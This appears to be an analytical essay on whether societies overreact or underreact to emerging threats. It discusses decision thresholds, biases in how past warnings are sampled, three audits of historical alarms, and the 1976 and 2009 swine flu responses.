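# Whether public errors about emerging threats lean toward underreaction

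## What the claim says and how a reaction is scored

An emerging threat is a possible large harm that is new or growing, and about which the evidence is still incomplete when people have to decide what to do. Examples are a new strain of influenza in its first weeks, the loss of stratospheric ozone in the 1970s, and, in the 1990s, the practice of storing years as two digits in computer programs. Such a threat usually comes with a public warning, made before anybody can know the outcome, that serious harm is possible or likely. Official bodies and most recognised experts take a position (the mainstream view). Governments and firms act or don't, and people argue for years afterwards about whether they did too much or too little.

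People who give warnings tend to think that errors about new dangers are mostly underreactions, with experts, officials and ordinary people taking the dangers too lightly and responding late. The rival view is that societies produce too much alarm. The political scientist John Mueller argued this strongly in a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. He wrote that every foreign policy threat of recent decades that Americans came to accept as significant ended up exaggerated, sometimes absurdly. He also noted that Americans had stayed remarkably calm about meteors and global warming. His claim therefore covers only threats that people had already accepted, and it is compatible with many others never being accepted.

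The obvious way to settle this would be to count overreactions and underreactions, but there has been little such counting. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, wrote that researchers did not know which failure is more frequent, and that scholars of intelligence and foreign policy had mostly studied underreaction. He thought this was risky because advice drawn only from missed warnings is always to warn more and act earlier, until there are more warnings than anyone can act on.

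### Three claims that travel together

"People underreact" can mean three things, and people who believe one usually believe the other two. The first is that forecasts are too low. A forecast error is the difference between predicted and actual harm, and the prediction can be too low or too high. The second is that responses come too late or are too small. This is a policy error, and so is responding too early or too much. Whether a response was an error depends on what people could know when they chose it. The third is that the public worries too little. This is a claim about attitudes, and too little worry may not affect forecasts or policy.

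In the 2009 influenza pandemic, an alarming forecast was too high, but part of the response was still too late. In August of that year, a panel of advisers to the US president published a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. That was about five times too high, according to the World Health Organization's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), an outside committee's review of how the agency had handled the outbreak. According to the same review, donated vaccine reached poorer countries slowly because donors, manufacturers and recipients had to negotiate over liability in the middle of the pandemic.

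Public worry may not match either the threat or the policy response. Indifference to a danger does no harm if engineers and regulators have it under control. Often, though, worry drives policy. *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change* (Maor, Tosun and Jordan, 2017) gives two examples. Researchers have found that mixtures of drug residues in rivers and lakes endanger aquatic life, but few voters have asked for rules and governments have done little. In France, mass protest against shale gas led the government to ban horizontal drilling, although the country has large reserves. A poll of public fear therefore helps to explain a response, but it can't show whether the response was the right size.

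### Costs, benefits and who weighs them

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has done much of the work of defining these errors. Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, began by noting that research on policy success and failure had no place for policy that is "too much" or "too soon". His general term is disproportionate policy, which means that a policy's costs don't fit its benefits, or its means don't fit its ends. In his plain-language definitions in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, an overreaction imposes costs without offsetting benefits, and an underreaction yields less net benefit than some other policy would have.

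Taken literally, those two definitions use different baselines. Suppose a government can spend 10, 30 or 80 units against a threat, averting expected harm worth 60, 90 or 95 units. The net benefits are 50, 60 and 15, so spending 30 is best. Spending 10 counts as an underreaction because spending 30 would have done better. But spending 80 doesn't count as an overreaction, because its benefits still exceed its costs, even though its net benefit is 45 lower than that of spending 30. Strictly, it would count as an underreaction too, since a different policy would have done better. Scoring historical cases this way would therefore produce a lean toward underreaction that comes from the definitions.

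The fix is to measure both errors against the same baseline, the response that looked best on the evidence available at the time. An underreaction is a response weaker or later than the evidence and stakes at the time justified, and an overreaction is one stronger or earlier. The direction of the error has to be explicit because the labels are easy to misapply. Maor, Tosun and Jordan suggest the European Union's carbon market as a possible overreaction because it repeatedly gave companies too many emission permits. But surplus permits loosen the cap on emissions, so by this definition the error was an underreaction.

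None of this implies that the people responsible made a mistake. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected leaders sometimes deliberately overreact to please voters or underreact to avoid blame. His favourite example of a success is Mario Draghi's 2012 promise that the European Central Bank would do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. The example is slightly odd, because if one sentence calmed the markets at little cost, only its wording was disproportionate.

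Daugbjerg and McConnell raise a stronger objection in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*. They argue that much of what Maor counts as disproportionate policy is proportionate politics, because politicians face threats to their programmes and their own standing as well as the threat in the news. *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, a legal study of the German courts during Covid, similarly concludes that when scientists are divided in a crisis, a judgment about proportion is also a political value judgment.

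Whether governments seem to have underreacted or overreacted to Covid depends on which literature a reader consults. A *Lancet* commission and three series of articles in *The BMJ* argued that governments could have done more. Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) reviewed both in *Incomplete assessments* and found that sentences about harm from the measures themselves made up less than 1 per cent of the 25 *BMJ* articles, none of which weighed costs against benefits. By contrast, Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, treat the lockdowns as a model case of overreaction and attribute them to spreading fear and to governments copying one another.

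Still, the objection is stronger as an account of why governments act than as a reason not to score them. A minister who closes a border to save her seat may be responding in proportion to the political danger, but her response can still be scored against the size of the epidemic. Meyer adds that people rarely dispute whether the harm is bad. They dispute how likely it is and what means to use against it, so values enter mainly through judgments about what the response gives up, such as a month of school or a month of visitors in a care home. A scorer can't remove those judgments but can state the weights and check whether changing them changes the verdict. Maor has kept looking for a firmer basis for scoring, and *The Ladder of Disproportionate Policy* (Maor 2024) offers what he regards as an objective scale.

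### What people could have known

How a threat turns out doesn't settle whether the response to it was sensible. The WHO review committee made this point in answer to critics who thought the organisation had wrongly raised the alarm about a pandemic over a mild flu, writing that reasonable criticism must rest "only on what was known at the time". The early numbers were frightening. Of 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals between late March and 1 June 2009, 58 became critically ill, and 41 per cent of those 58 died. According to the committee, severity remained very uncertain until after countries' deadline for ordering vaccine.

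Meyer, by contrast, argues that WHO forecast the spread correctly but was too slow to recognise and announce that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and so caused overreaction in many countries. Both sides agree that reactions should be judged by the evidence of the time, but they disagree about the week by which a competent agency could have known how lethal the virus was. The standard has to be what people could have known, not just what they did know, because otherwise an agency that never looked for evidence would always have an excuse.

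Hindsight distorts judgments of both underreaction and overreaction. After a disaster, old warnings look clearer than they were. Meyer notes that many of the supposedly plentiful early warnings of the Rwandan genocide turn out, on closer examination, to have been vague or not credible. When no disaster follows, a sensible precaution starts to look like panic. Judgments can also change over time, and Maor, Tosun and Jordan point out that a climate measure that seems excessive in one decade may seem about right in the next.

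### The action threshold

How likely must a harm be before acting makes sense? Suppose that acting costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, which would otherwise come with probability *p*. Whoever acts pays *C*, whether or not the threat was real. Whoever waits pays nothing if the threat comes to nothing and *L* if it doesn't, which averages out at *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when

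*p* > *C*/*L*.

That ratio is the action threshold. If the loss is 100 times the cost of preventing it, the threshold is 1 per cent. A warning of a 5 per cent chance is five times that, so acting is right even though 19 times in 20 nothing would have happened anyway. Over twenty such warnings, someone who always acts spends 20 times *C*, while someone who always waits should expect to lose 100 times *C*.

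Woods (2022) turned this into a story in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*. The boy shouts that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, and the villagers find none and dismiss him as an alarmist. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. According to the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, if the carnage would be a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent it. The blogger recommends scoring the whole track record of a person or movement and no longer treating one unfulfilled warning as a disgrace.

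Track records have to be long, however. If a forecaster gives twenty separate 5 per cent warnings and each estimate is correct, there is still about a 36 per cent chance that none of the threats will occur (0.95 to the power of 20). If the true chance were only 1 per cent each time, that figure would be about 82 per cent. Twenty warnings without an event therefore favour the lower estimate by little more than two to one, which is weak evidence for calling the forecaster either alarmist or prudent.

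The formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it only halves the loss, the threshold doubles. *C* should include the good that the same money and attention would have done against other dangers. The formula also ignores the value of waiting, which may bring better information, though it usually leaves fewer options. When *L* is enormous, *C*/*L* is almost zero and nearly any proposed threat exceeds it, so the decision depends on whether someone can defend the estimate of *p*.

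False alarms can also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added this effect to the weather forecaster's version of the formula by letting the share of people who comply depend on the false alarm rate. The best threshold for issuing a warning then depends on the audience as well as on *C* and *L*. The size of the effect varies. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, reports that one false alarm usually does not reduce the next response if the public understands why it happened, but that hazards with a high ratio of false alarms do get less early action over time.

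### Four outcomes, three of them quiet

Strictly, a false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. A missed warning is a true warning that drew little or no action in time. Sorting warnings by whether they were true and whether they drew a substantial response gives four outcomes.

| | People acted in time | People did not act |
|---|---|---|
| The warning was true | Heeded: they pay *C*, and no disaster comes | Missed: they lose *L* |
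| The warning was a false alarm | Acted on: they pay *C*, and no disaster comes | Ignored: they pay nothing, and no disaster comes |

In both boxes of the left-hand column, people spent money and nothing happened, so the two look the same from outside. This is called the prevention paradox. Successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed, so it can look like overreaction. (Epidemiologists also use the phrase for Geoffrey Rose's observation that a measure can do a population great good while doing very little for each member of it.) In the wolf example, a village that always turns out will see twenty quiet nights in twenty, and the villagers can't tell from the quiet alone which night the boy was right.

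A sceptic who counts every quiet outcome as a false alarm will therefore find far too much overreaction. But the paradox also helps anyone defending a useless precaution, since "it would have been terrible if we hadn't" can be said in every case. Telling a heeded warning from a false alarm takes evidence beyond the quiet outcome itself, such as whether places that did less fared worse, whether the harm was already under way and measurable when the response began, and whether the mechanism behind the warning held up when people tested it.

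A reaction should be judged by the evidence available at the time, not by the outcome. Acting on a false alarm was correct if the probability was above the threshold, and missing a true warning was not an error if the probability was below it. Raw counts therefore cannot show systematic bias, meaning errors that fall on one side more often, or by more, than chance would produce. A perfectly calibrated society that acted on 5 per cent threats would, on average, respond to nineteen false alarms for every true one. The test for bias is whether responses tend to begin well above or well below the threshold. The result depends on which warnings are counted, because missed warnings leave damage and inquiries behind, while ignored false alarms leave almost nothing.

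### The common score

Comparing reactions to a virus and a banking crisis requires a score that fits both. The score covers the size of the forecast harm, the timing of the response, its scale, and which group erred. Meyer's similar typology splits the assessment of a threat into probability and severity, splits the response into scale and scope (whether it backfires or creates new dangers), and adds timeliness. His six pilot cases can't show which error is more common, because he picked three overreactions and three underreactions.

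Scoring a forecast means comparing the harm the mainstream view predicted with the harm that occurred, and recording whether the prediction was too high or too low. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts should instead be compared with an estimate of the harm that would have occurred without the response. Spread and severity also need separate scores. Woods lists the 2009 flu among the scares that never became global pandemics. It did spread worldwide, but it killed far fewer people than planners had feared.

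The clock for scoring a response starts when the available evidence puts the threat's probability over the threshold. If it started at the first lone warning, nearly every response would count as late, and almost none would if it started at the disaster. The same threat can also draw underreaction at one time and overreaction at another, so a case may need one score for its first year and another for its third. *Disproportionate policy response* (Maor, 2017) treats such swings as the normal course of policy.

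Scale means the size of the response compared with the best alternative visible at the time, counting the harms of the response as well as those of the threat. The last part, who erred, distinguishes forecasters, decision-makers, lone warners and the general public. For example, Meyer argues that American intelligence assessments of Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003 were broadly right given the information available, and that politicians distorted them. A single score for "the authorities" could not represent this reading, which is contested.

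The Icelandic ash cloud of 2010 shows how a reaction is scored. The volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April. Under international guidance, aircraft were to avoid ash at any concentration, so Europe's aviation authorities, led by the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, closed northern European airspace. Within three days, daily flights had fallen by more than 80 per cent. The closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities had changed how they measured ash and were letting flights resume under a system of three concentration zones. The forecast of danger was too high, the response was immediate, and its scale was too large for most of the week. Regulators made the error without pressure from a panicking public. Meyer scores the whole episode as an overreaction. That seems fair for the fourth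 day but harder to say of the first, when the guidance set no safe level.

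## Which past warnings to count

Three research teams have checked how many past warnings were right, and they got very different results. One judged somewhat more than half of the warnings it reviewed true, and another judged none accurate. The third examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and accepted only four. All three worked mostly on health and environmental hazards, and some of these, such as radon gas in homes, appear on more than one list. The teams differed mainly in where they looked for cases and what they counted as a mistake.

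### Thirty-one warnings from the American news

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, reassessed 31 cases from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already studied. He chose old cases because opinion on many of them had changed since Lawless's book came out in 1977. Lawless's team had found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and Lawless picked 45 for detailed study. He wanted them to be representative but didn't follow fixed criteria closely, and he left out transport accidents, mine disasters and other routine or workplace dangers.

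Mazur found 18 warnings valid and 13 not, or 58 per cent valid, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future. If the 31 were a random sample from some larger population of warnings, the 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 41 to 74 per cent, so valid warnings could be a minority. The sample wasn't random, though, because every case had to make the news and then catch Lawless's attention, and the interval doesn't allow for that.

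The 58 per cent is a base rate, the share of past warnings of a given kind that proved true, before anyone considers the details of a new one. It does not measure the quality of the responses. A true warning can still set off an excessive response, and a society could handle all 31 of these warnings badly without changing the figure.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings more often proved true when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government official or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health threats. Hyped warnings, for which sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to get coverage, were as likely to be true as the rest, so hype is no reason to trust a warning more or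 less.

With 31 cases and several signs to try, some pattern was likely to turn up by chance, so the first two signs need testing on other warnings. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about DDT and other pesticides, is a famous exception to both. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a research scientist, and her book came out soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. Her warning should have looked doubtful on both signs, but DDT did harm wildlife.

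Even with a good list and decades of hindsight, a single warning can be hard to mark true or false. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001), an article from the same project, examines warnings against adding fluoride to drinking water. Mazur relied on a 1993 review by the US National Research Council because so much of the literature sets out either to promote fluoridation or to discredit it. The review, which drew on more than 50 population studies, found no credible evidence for opponents' claim that fluoride in water causes cancer. It confirmed their warning that fluoride stains some people's teeth, but studies of hip fractures, which they had also warned about, contradicted one another.

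Mazur still thinks American health officials were reckless. They began a ten-year trial in 1945 and meant to wait for the results, but in 1950 they recommended fluoridation for the whole country. By then they had crude comparisons of death rates between towns, plus examinations of children who had drunk the treated water for three or four years. Judged by what people could have known, they underreacted to a warning whose worst part turned out to be false, and a count of true and false warnings would miss that.

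The larger problem with Mazur's sample is that every warning in it got attention. A review in the library magazine *Choice*, quoted by the publisher of Mazur's book, pointed out that there was no comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true. Someone who believes that people habitually underreact would most want to count those cases.

### Twenty-six alarms, none of them accurate

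Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tried to predict how alarm over global warming would end by looking at how similar alarms had ended, a method they call structured analogies. They asked experts to name other occasions when many people had feared a forecast of serious harm that looked expensive to prevent. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011), an unpublished manuscript, reports that they received 71 proposals and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to be based on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the physical environment, be endorsed by experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. By their coding, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate, and governments acted in 23 cases and did harm in 20.

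The complete list is in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), which Armstrong presented as testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Some entries clearly belong on a list of false alarms, such as the predictions of mass famine by Thomas Malthus in 1798 and Paul Ehrlich in 1968. But the list also includes lead in petrol (1928), asbestos and lung disease (1939), second-hand smoke (1971), acid rain (1974) and damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (1985). It needs a closer look because it counts asbestos as a false alarm.

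Armstrong and Green did the coding themselves. They rated each forecast from −1 (wrong direction) through 0 (no effect or a minor one) to +1 (accurate), and no forecast got +1. They called the findings preliminary and invited others to check their work. At that point they had published short descriptions of nine of the 26 cases.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach and checked the two entries he knew something about, radon and the fear that electrical wiring causes cancer. Green and Armstrong had scored both forecasts −1, which taken literally means that power lines protect people from cancer and that radon in the home saves lives. Gelman's impression was that the consensus on wiring is no effect, which should be a 0. As far as he knew, the accepted estimate for radon was still several thousand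 extra cancers a year in the United States.

Gelman also disputed the coding of radon policy as a substantive government intervention that had done harm. The Environmental Protection Agency mainly recommended that owners test their houses and fix those with radon above a set level. He guessed that most observers would say this had saved lives at a reasonable cost. In the comments, a reader called Phil recoded the whole radon entry, changing the forecast from −1 to +1 and the effect of policy from harmful to uncertain, or perhaps beneficial.

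Correcting only the radon entry would make the score one accurate forecast in 26, which would barely improve the record of alarms. But Gelman checked two entries and found both miscoded, and it is easy to check more. The evidence that asbestos, lead and second-hand smoke cause harm is overwhelming. In other cases the coders narrowed a warning, which made it easier to judge wrong. Their description of the DDT alarm mentions fears for other species, but their account of the outcome covers only people.

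The entry criteria would bias the result even if the coding were perfect. An alarm had to have the backing of experts, politicians and the media to be included, so warnings that the authorities dismissed could not appear. Natural threats, such as new strains of influenza, were also excluded. A sample of alarms that powerful people believed could be a fair place to look for overreaction, but it would not show whether a society had ignored every lone warner for two centuries.

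### Eighty-eight alleged cases of needless regulation

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined critics' claim that the precautionary principle leads to rules against minor or imaginary risks. Under this principle, regulators should act against a serious danger before the proof is complete. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless.

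They then counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the activity did not pose that risk. A ban, a restriction or a compulsory label counted as action, but a decision to do more research didn't. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner on the same work, lists all 88 cases with their categories.

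| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised an alarm, but regulators took no action | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
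| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Action against one risk would create another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk they suspected was not there | Saccharin |

The four accepted cases, all American, are the 1976 programme to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, the 1977 warning labels on saccharin, the long reluctance to permit food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn as insurance against a blight, which returned but did far less damage than the year before. Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, and the researchers concluded that worry about false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

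The count depends heavily on the definition. The critics had complained about rules against risks that don't exist and excessive rules against minor risks, but the definition can detect only the first. For example, a 1996 US government assessment of acid rain found damage to some highly sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir, but no known harm to most forest ecosystems. The risk was real, so the case goes into the first row of the table, even though the critics were arguing about whether the rules were proportionate to the damage.

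The high bar for declaring something harmless also keeps down the number of regulations counted as needless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If safety is that hard to show, few regulations will ever qualify as needless, so the 32 open cases leave the total very uncertain. If regulators had acted in all of them and every one turned out harmless, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41 per cent.

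The other categories also exclude some plausible overreactions. The scare over autism and the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine is not a regulatory error, because no health agency withdrew the vaccine, but British parents reacted strongly enough that vaccination rates fell. Hansen and Tickner argue that fear of accidents only partly explains the halt in building nuclear plants, since American orders for new plants had begun to collapse before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, largely because of cost. That is a decent argument about what caused the halt, but it doesn't settle whether the fear was proportionate.

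One feature of the test works in the opposite direction. It classifies decisions by their outcomes, so it can count sensible ones as errors. Hansen and Tickner make this point about saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. Nobody could have known that in 1977. They also doubt that the swine flu decision was an overreaction given the science of the time. Judged by the evidence available when people acted, their list might contain two confirmed overreactions.

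In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called the project an excellent idea but objected that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. He said the team treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as established causes. He also said it counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dioxin risk was real. He argued that such criteria can make a non-existent risk look real, and that this alone might explain why the team found so few false positives.

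This objection seems right in principle, though it is hard to say how many cases it would reclassify. The 28 real risks include acid rain and the ozone layer, where the evidence is strong, but also monosodium glutamate. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, and say they laid out their reasoning so that others could repeat it. Their central finding probably still holds in a weaker form. A good share of the regulations that critics had called needless dealt with real hazards, and for a larger share the question was still open.

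### Why complaints about overreaction can't measure underreaction

Hansen and Tickner go further and say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, meaning dangers that regulators failed to act on. Their 88 cases can't support that comparison, because the search used words for excess and so found actions and alarms that somebody thought excessive. It wasn't designed to find true warnings that nobody acted on, and there is no reason to expect those in a literature about over-regulation.

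Imagine two countries that each act on a few hundred warnings. In both, critics complain about 88 of the actions and a panel upholds four complaints. The first country has overlooked five true warnings and the second has overlooked 500. The panel would still uphold 4 out of 88 in both, because it sees only the complaints. That figure measures how reliable the critics are. Estimating the rate of underreaction would also require a count of the true warnings that people failed to act on, and both counts would have to come from the same pool of warnings.

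The missed warnings that Hansen and Tickner had in mind came from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. Its first volume, published in 2001, covered 14 hazards, including asbestos, and a second followed in 2013. Hansen and Tickner say every case in the first volume was a false negative. The editors also looked for false positives by inviting industry representatives to submit examples of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged. This is some evidence that such cases are rare, since industry had a strong incentive to supply good examples, but the editors decided what was suitable.

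### How samples go wrong

The *Late lessons* reports are a sample of disasters. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which draws the first volume together, explains that the editors asked each case's author four questions, beginning with when the first credible scientific early warning came, which assumes that there was one. An author who starts from a known harm such as asbestos and searches backwards will nearly always find somebody who saw it coming, because somebody has warned about almost everything. This method doesn't show how many equally credible warnings from the same period were not followed by harm. The histories are still useful for showing how officials ignored evidence, and the agency's *Conclusions* describe even "loud and late" warnings that people ignored, but the histories can't show how often this happens.

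Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy's book *Warnings* raises a similar difficulty. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) credited them in a review with above-average skill in choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they chose. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the method would also have picked warnings that turned out to be wrong.

Counting only scares gives the opposite result. *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group, covers cranberries, DDT, cyclamates, saccharin, Love Canal, Three Mile Island and others. As its title indicates, it excludes warnings that proved true. It was also one of the few sources that supplied most of the 88 cases in Hansen's audit, so the audit relied partly on a list compiled by the opposing side.

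Partisanship can affect how past warnings are coded as well as which ones are listed. Armstrong told Congress that he and his colleagues had first concluded that the global warming alarm was "an anti-scientific political movement" and then turned to the analogies. So they already had a firm view of that alarm when they judged whether past ones had been accurate. Hansen's team had a view too, though it published its criteria and a verdict on every case. Mazur relied on an independent expert panel for fluoride, which is a better defence against bias than good intentions, although a panel can also be wrong.

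The verdict on a hazard can depend on who codes it. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, is a late lesson in the European Environment Agency's first volume, an inaccurate alarm for Green and Armstrong, and an open question for Hansen and colleagues. Some of this disagreement arises because coders can choose different warnings to assess, such as that the disease would infect people at all or that it would kill them in huge numbers.

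Some warnings are too recent to judge. Green and Armstrong date the warning about cancer from mobile phone towers to 2008, and by March 2011 they had coded it as inaccurate. Three years was too short to tell, because cancers can take decades to develop. Hansen and Tickner list handsets as an open case partly because few people had used them for more than ten years. Mazur avoided most of this problem by going back a generation, but society then had different regulators and news media. Older warnings aren't always settled either, since the argument over fluoride had lasted 50 years when he wrote about it.

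### A fair sample, and the five cases

To avoid choosing warnings with hindsight, researchers can list them by date and source before looking at outcomes. They might take one medical journal, one newspaper and the minutes of one government advisory committee for the years 1985 to 1990, and write down every statement that a serious harm was possible or likely. Each entry would record who gave the warning, what harm they forecast, how likely they thought it was, and when they expected it by. The researchers would find out what happened only after closing the list. They would score whether each warning was correct separately from the response to it, use coders from both sides of the debate, and keep unresolved cases in the total so that readers can see the range of possible results.

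A list like that would contain true warnings that people heeded or missed and false alarms that they acted on or ignored, in roughly their real proportions. It would still leave out dangers that nobody wrote about and warnings that went no further than a manager. Most entries would be forgotten scares, so the list would be tedious to make, which is probably why so few people have tried.

Of the three audits, Mazur's comes closest. According to the summary of his research grant on Grantome, a database of publicly funded projects, he started from an existing collection of cases and planned to judge them with hindsight before searching for signs that separated true warnings from false ones. Lawless had chosen those cases in the 1970s, when the outcome of many was still in doubt. If anyone still has the full list of more than 200 episodes, re-judging all of them would be better than any of the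 three audits.

The next five cases are pandemics, ozone depletion, the Y2K computer problem, financial contagion and climate change. They fall well short of the rule, since all of them are famous and fame depends partly on how things turned out. Ozone and climate change are standard examples for people who think societies respond too slowly, and Y2K is a standard example for people who think societies panic. Together the cases cover a range of arguments, but their mix of outcomes results from how they were chosen. Five is also too few for a statistical test to detect anything but an extreme lean.

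All five eventually drew the attention of governments as well, so the sample omits warnings that everyone ignored and brief scares that did no harm. Pandemics and financial contagion each cover many warnings, and the score for each depends on which outbreaks or crises are included. Climate change is still unfolding, so any verdict on its forecasts covers only the harm that has appeared so far.

These cases have unusually good records. For each, the records show what the mainstream view was at a given date, what the lone warners said, what governments spent and when, and often what happened in places that did less. That is enough to score the errors within a case and look for their causes, but far too little to say how often societies underreact.

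## Pandemics

Unlike most threats, new infections emerge every few years, and much the same agencies respond each time. Officials often try not to repeat the mistake of the last outbreak. Since 1976, they and their forecasters have erred toward both overreaction and underreaction, sometimes within a single outbreak.

### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a new influenza virus killed one soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and made 12 others seriously ill. Later blood tests suggested that as many as 230 soldiers had caught it. The virus resembled the one scientists thought had caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had antibodies to it. In the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, vaccine had arrived too late to do much good. But nobody could find the new virus spreading outside the base.

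Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed the government's response to swine flu in 1976 for the US health department in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. Nobody collected these estimates, and President Gerald Ford heard little more than that a pandemic was possible and might resemble the one in 1918.

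In March David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent the government a memo with four options, ranging from doing nothing special to a wholly federal vaccination programme. He recommended a mixed programme, in which the government would buy the vaccine and public and private doctors would give it. He argued that an administration could bear unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. A member of the CDC's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but this never became a serious option. Flu can cross a country in weeks, while delivering the vaccine takes months and protection takes another two weeks to develop. Officials also imagined having to explain why the vaccine had sat in refrigerators while people died.

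On 24 March Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress took on the liability. Vaccination began on 1 October. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who had it, and the epidemic it was meant to prevent did not occur.

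The decision to make the vaccine still looks sound. With a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, spending $135 million to prevent it was worthwhile if the pandemic would have cost more than $6.75 billion, and a repeat of 1918 would have cost far more. Manufacturers also had to start in spring to have doses by autumn.

The decision to start vaccinating in October is harder to defend than the decision to make the vaccine, because by then doctors had looked for the virus for eight months, including a southern winter, without finding an outbreak. Even so, the case against it is weaker than the programme's reputation suggests. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 1 in 1,000 and, generously, that vaccinating early instead of stockpiling would have saved 30,000 lives in a pandemic like that of 1957. The expected saving is then 30 lives, and about 30 vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome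 died. The programme was therefore an overreaction if the chance in October was below about 1 in 1,000, or if the money and the loss of public trust count for much. Either way, Neustadt and Fineberg seem right in their main criticism, which is that officials tied the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and did not set a date for reconsidering or say what evidence would make them do so.

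### H1N1, 2009

The American government remembered this in 2009, when another flu virus of swine origin appeared. In May it paid for bulk vaccine and postponed the decision on whether to use it. This time the virus did spread worldwide, and the first American doses arrived only in October, when the autumn wave was near its peak.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic killed far fewer people than planners' scenarios suggested. American advisers presented a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths, and the CDC later estimated about 12,500. British planners worked with a range of 19,000 to 65,000 deaths in July 2009 and cut their worst case to 1,000 by October. In the end, 457 people died. The British figures described a "reasonable worst case", which should exceed the actual outcome nearly every time. A worst case of 65,000 was a mistake only if it was too unlikely to be worth preparing for, which was hard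 to know in July because doctors were still unsure how many mild cases they were missing.

Part of the overspending came from the design of the contracts. Britain and several other European countries had agreed in advance to buy pandemic vaccine once WHO declared its highest alert, phase 6. WHO defined the phases by how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, so declaring phase 6 on 11 June triggered orders that governments had sized for a much deadlier disease. Governments had other visible options, such as waiting for a measure of severity, buying only for people at high risk, or insisting on a right to cancel. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response in 2010, found that only one of the two main suppliers' contracts had a break clause. She estimated that the response cost £1.2 billion but still judged it proportionate.

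The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, was much harsher. In its June 2010 report, the British MP Paul Flynn accused WHO of promoting a "vastly overrated" threat, wasting public money and frightening people needlessly. He also suspected that the drug industry had influenced WHO. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, and journalists had just shown that some of the people who wrote its earlier guidance on antiviral drugs had worked for the manufacturers.

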